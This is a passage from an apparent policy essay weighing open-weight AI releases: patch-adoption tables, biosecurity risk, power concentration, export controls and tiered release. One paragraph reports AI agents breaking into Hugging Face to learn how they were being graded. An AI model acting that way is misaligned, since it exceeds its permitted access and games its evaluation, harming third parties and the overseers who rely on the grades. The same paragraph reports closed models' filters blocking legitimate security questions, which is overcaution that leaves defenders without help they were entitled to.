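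These points hold better for companies that write software than for a hospital that runs old equipment and has to wait for somebody else's update. The hospital is also in more danger if mediocre intruders gain a lot, even if elite ones gain little.

After a flaw is found, the software's maker must write a fix and users must install it. The table shows why installation matters. It assumes that a fix is ready on the first day and that a constant share of the remaining users install it each day. The installation speeds are invented. The two delays are roughly Z.ai's delay before publishing GLM-5.3 and the time between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3.

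| Time for half the users to install a fix | Still exposed after two weeks | Still exposed after five months |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 25% | Almost none |
| One month | 72% | 3% |
| Three months | 90% | 31% |
| Six months | 95% | 56% |

A two-week delay protects few users other than those who update fastest. A five-month delay does much more for users who update within a month, but far less for the slowest. Actual protection will be lower in both cases, because vendors rarely have a fix on the first day. Lambert expects the steep rise in reported flaws to take a long time to level off. If he is right, defenders may eventually gain the advantage but still have a bad year or two first.

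A stronger objection to the premise is that defenders may not need downloadable weights. Saxe wants the best closed models to be widely available for security work, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. This would give a software company looking for bugs most of the benefit of open weights, and attackers are likely to avoid a monitored service. Comparing release with no access therefore overstates its benefit to defenders, just as comparing a model with a search engine overstates its risk.

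Hosted access does sometimes fail defenders. According to Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July to find out how OpenAI was grading them. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's questions about the attack set off the closed models' security filters, so it turned to an open model. Providers could fix this by switching off the filters for defenders whose identity they have checked in advance. Until they do, a security team has good reason to keep a capable open model on its own machines. This doesn't mean the team needs every new open model; Hugging Face managed with GLM-5.2.

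Open weights seem to help defenders less in biology. Amodei worries that a capable model could let people quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even in the best case. His example is Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid-19 vaccine programme. Free copies of the weights would do little to shorten a clinical trial. The laboratory evidence so far gives no sign that models make most novices this dangerous, but if one did, the defensive benefits of releasing its weights would do almost nothing to offset the danger. Companies that make DNA to order could screen what they sell, which would help whether or not anybody published weights.

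### Power over closed models

In 2023, Seger argued for keeping some models closed. In October 2026, according to Newsroom America, Seger told MIT Technology Review that the clearest argument for open models is preventing a mass concentration of power. These views are compatible, because a person can think such concentration is a serious danger and still want the most hazardous models kept closed.

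When a developer withholds a model's weights, users can lose access to the model through a decision in which they have no say. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign national access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everybody. According to *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026), the government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. A hospital in Norway or a bank in Brazil that had built its work around Fable 5 would have lost access overnight, but would have been unaffected if it had been running a downloaded model.

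Open weights disperse some kinds of power much better than others. They make users less dependent on the provider of today's model, but only a few companies can afford to train the next one, and those companies alone decide what it will be like and whether to publish it. Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for conquest or repression, and he considers it irrelevant to that danger whether the government's models are open. The most dangerous model may be one that only the government's army ever sees.

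The premise is therefore a good reason to keep some capable open models available and to keep them from falling too far behind closed ones. It supports a particular release only to the extent that the release helps do either. It is perhaps the most important consideration for a government deciding whether to ban open weights altogether, but a developer deciding whether to hold back one model for three months can give it much less weight.

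### Restrictions short of a ban

Most proposals lie between a ban and unrestricted publication. What they can achieve depends on whom they can reach.

| Proposal | Developers under the same law | Foreign developers | Anonymous publishers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on using foreign models | No effect on what they publish | Fewer customers; publication continues | No effect |
| Tiered release | Binding if it becomes law | Binding only by agreement | No effect |
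| Mandatory testing before release | Binding | Binding only by agreement | No effect |
| Limits on chips and distillation | Little effect | Slower training; no effect on finished models | Little effect |
| Duties for hosting companies and download sites | Binding through the host | Partly effective, where the host is in reach | Removes the easiest copies |
| Public money for safer open models | A reward for those who qualify | Competition | No effect |

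A ban on American companies' use of Chinese models is the easiest of these to enforce but the least useful against misuse because, as Amodei points out, people who attack hospitals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the administration also weighed sanctions against Chinese laboratories accused of stealing research through distillation. Sanctions could make it harder for a laboratory to earn money or buy chips, but they would not remove existing copies of its models.

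Özcan and colleagues propose tiers, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In their shorter essay for Transformer, they add that some weights might one day be open only to verified users with approved purposes. Like any gated download, this restriction would work only for small groups. The main difficulty, which they describe themselves, is that without a common standard, one company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous.

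Mandatory testing has the widest stated support. Amodei would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He admits that testing would have to be global to work, and hopes that China would cooperate at least on biological weapons, since it would suffer from them too. Hedlin thinks the United States could negotiate more credibly if it had frontier open-weight models of its own, because both governments would then be restricting their own companies. Without such models, American proposals might look like an excuse for holding back China's industry. He wants the government to encourage their development by promising tens of billions of dollars to developers that meet set criteria for performance and safety. The money could pay for better safeguards, but it would also pay for more capable models that anybody could download, so the safety criteria would have to include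 a worst-case test.

Governments have more control over physical things and large businesses than over files. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after developers have lost control of published weights, but only at the right chokepoints. Before training, the clearest chokepoint is chips. After publication, the nearest equivalent is the company that rents out processors or hosts the model, because few people can run the largest models at home. A law could require these companies to know their customers and respond to reports of abuse. It would not cover use of models that fit on a laptop, which improve every year.

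In the United States, a law against publishing the weights themselves would also face a First Amendment obstacle. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system should include the constitutional protections for speech regardless. Those protections could give a small collective a prompt decision and a right of appeal, when it might otherwise never get a reply.

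Anonymous publishers are a smaller problem than they seem, because hardly anyone could secretly obtain the money and data centre needed to train a leading model. Somebody who anonymously posts a dangerous model has most likely stolen it, leaked it, or altered one that a known developer published. The remedies are good security at the laboratories, few recipients for restricted weights, and care over the original release, and a rule aimed at the anonymous publisher would add little to these.

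A country acting alone can thus govern its own developers and hosts, slow down foreign ones, and gain some months of delay. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's CEO Jensen Huang defends open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that American lawmakers acknowledge how hard open systems are to control. The delay is worth having if defenders use it, but it is not worth much if the law also drives careful developers to stop releasing open weights while careless ones continue.

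### Facts, values and what would change minds

Much of the disagreement is about facts, and better evidence could narrow it.

| Disputed fact | Evidence for more restriction | Evidence for more release |
|---|---|---|
| Whether open models increase computer crime | Losses jump after major open releases, most of all among slow updaters | Several strong releases pass without a change in the trend |
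| Whether withholding achieves anything | A withheld skill stays unavailable for a year or more | Equivalent weights appear within weeks each time |
| Whether biology favours attackers | Novices with an altered open model succeed at laboratory work where others fail | Trials with current models find no such effect, and DNA suppliers catch test orders |
| Whether hosted models serve defenders | Vetted defenders get unfiltered access and keep it | Providers or governments keep cutting them off |

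In October, Lambert and Florian Brand spent part of a podcast, *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), discussing whether they had been wrong about open models and hacking, and what would change their minds. Amodei says that testing should decide whether open models pose a greater risk, which commits him to accepting a reassuring result. He has not said which result would be reassuring enough, and a numerical threshold from either side would be more useful than another open letter.

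Other disagreements would remain even with perfect evidence. Two people could agree that a release will help a million users a little and has one chance in 10,000 of contributing to a massacre, and still disagree about whether to go ahead. They could differ over whether the burden of proof falls on the developer who wants to publish or the official who wants to stop it, and over how much danger is worth accepting so that no company or government can switch off a tool that others depend on. A developer has to take a position on these questions whenever it sets a threshold. The risk also falls on people who will never use the model and have not been consulted.
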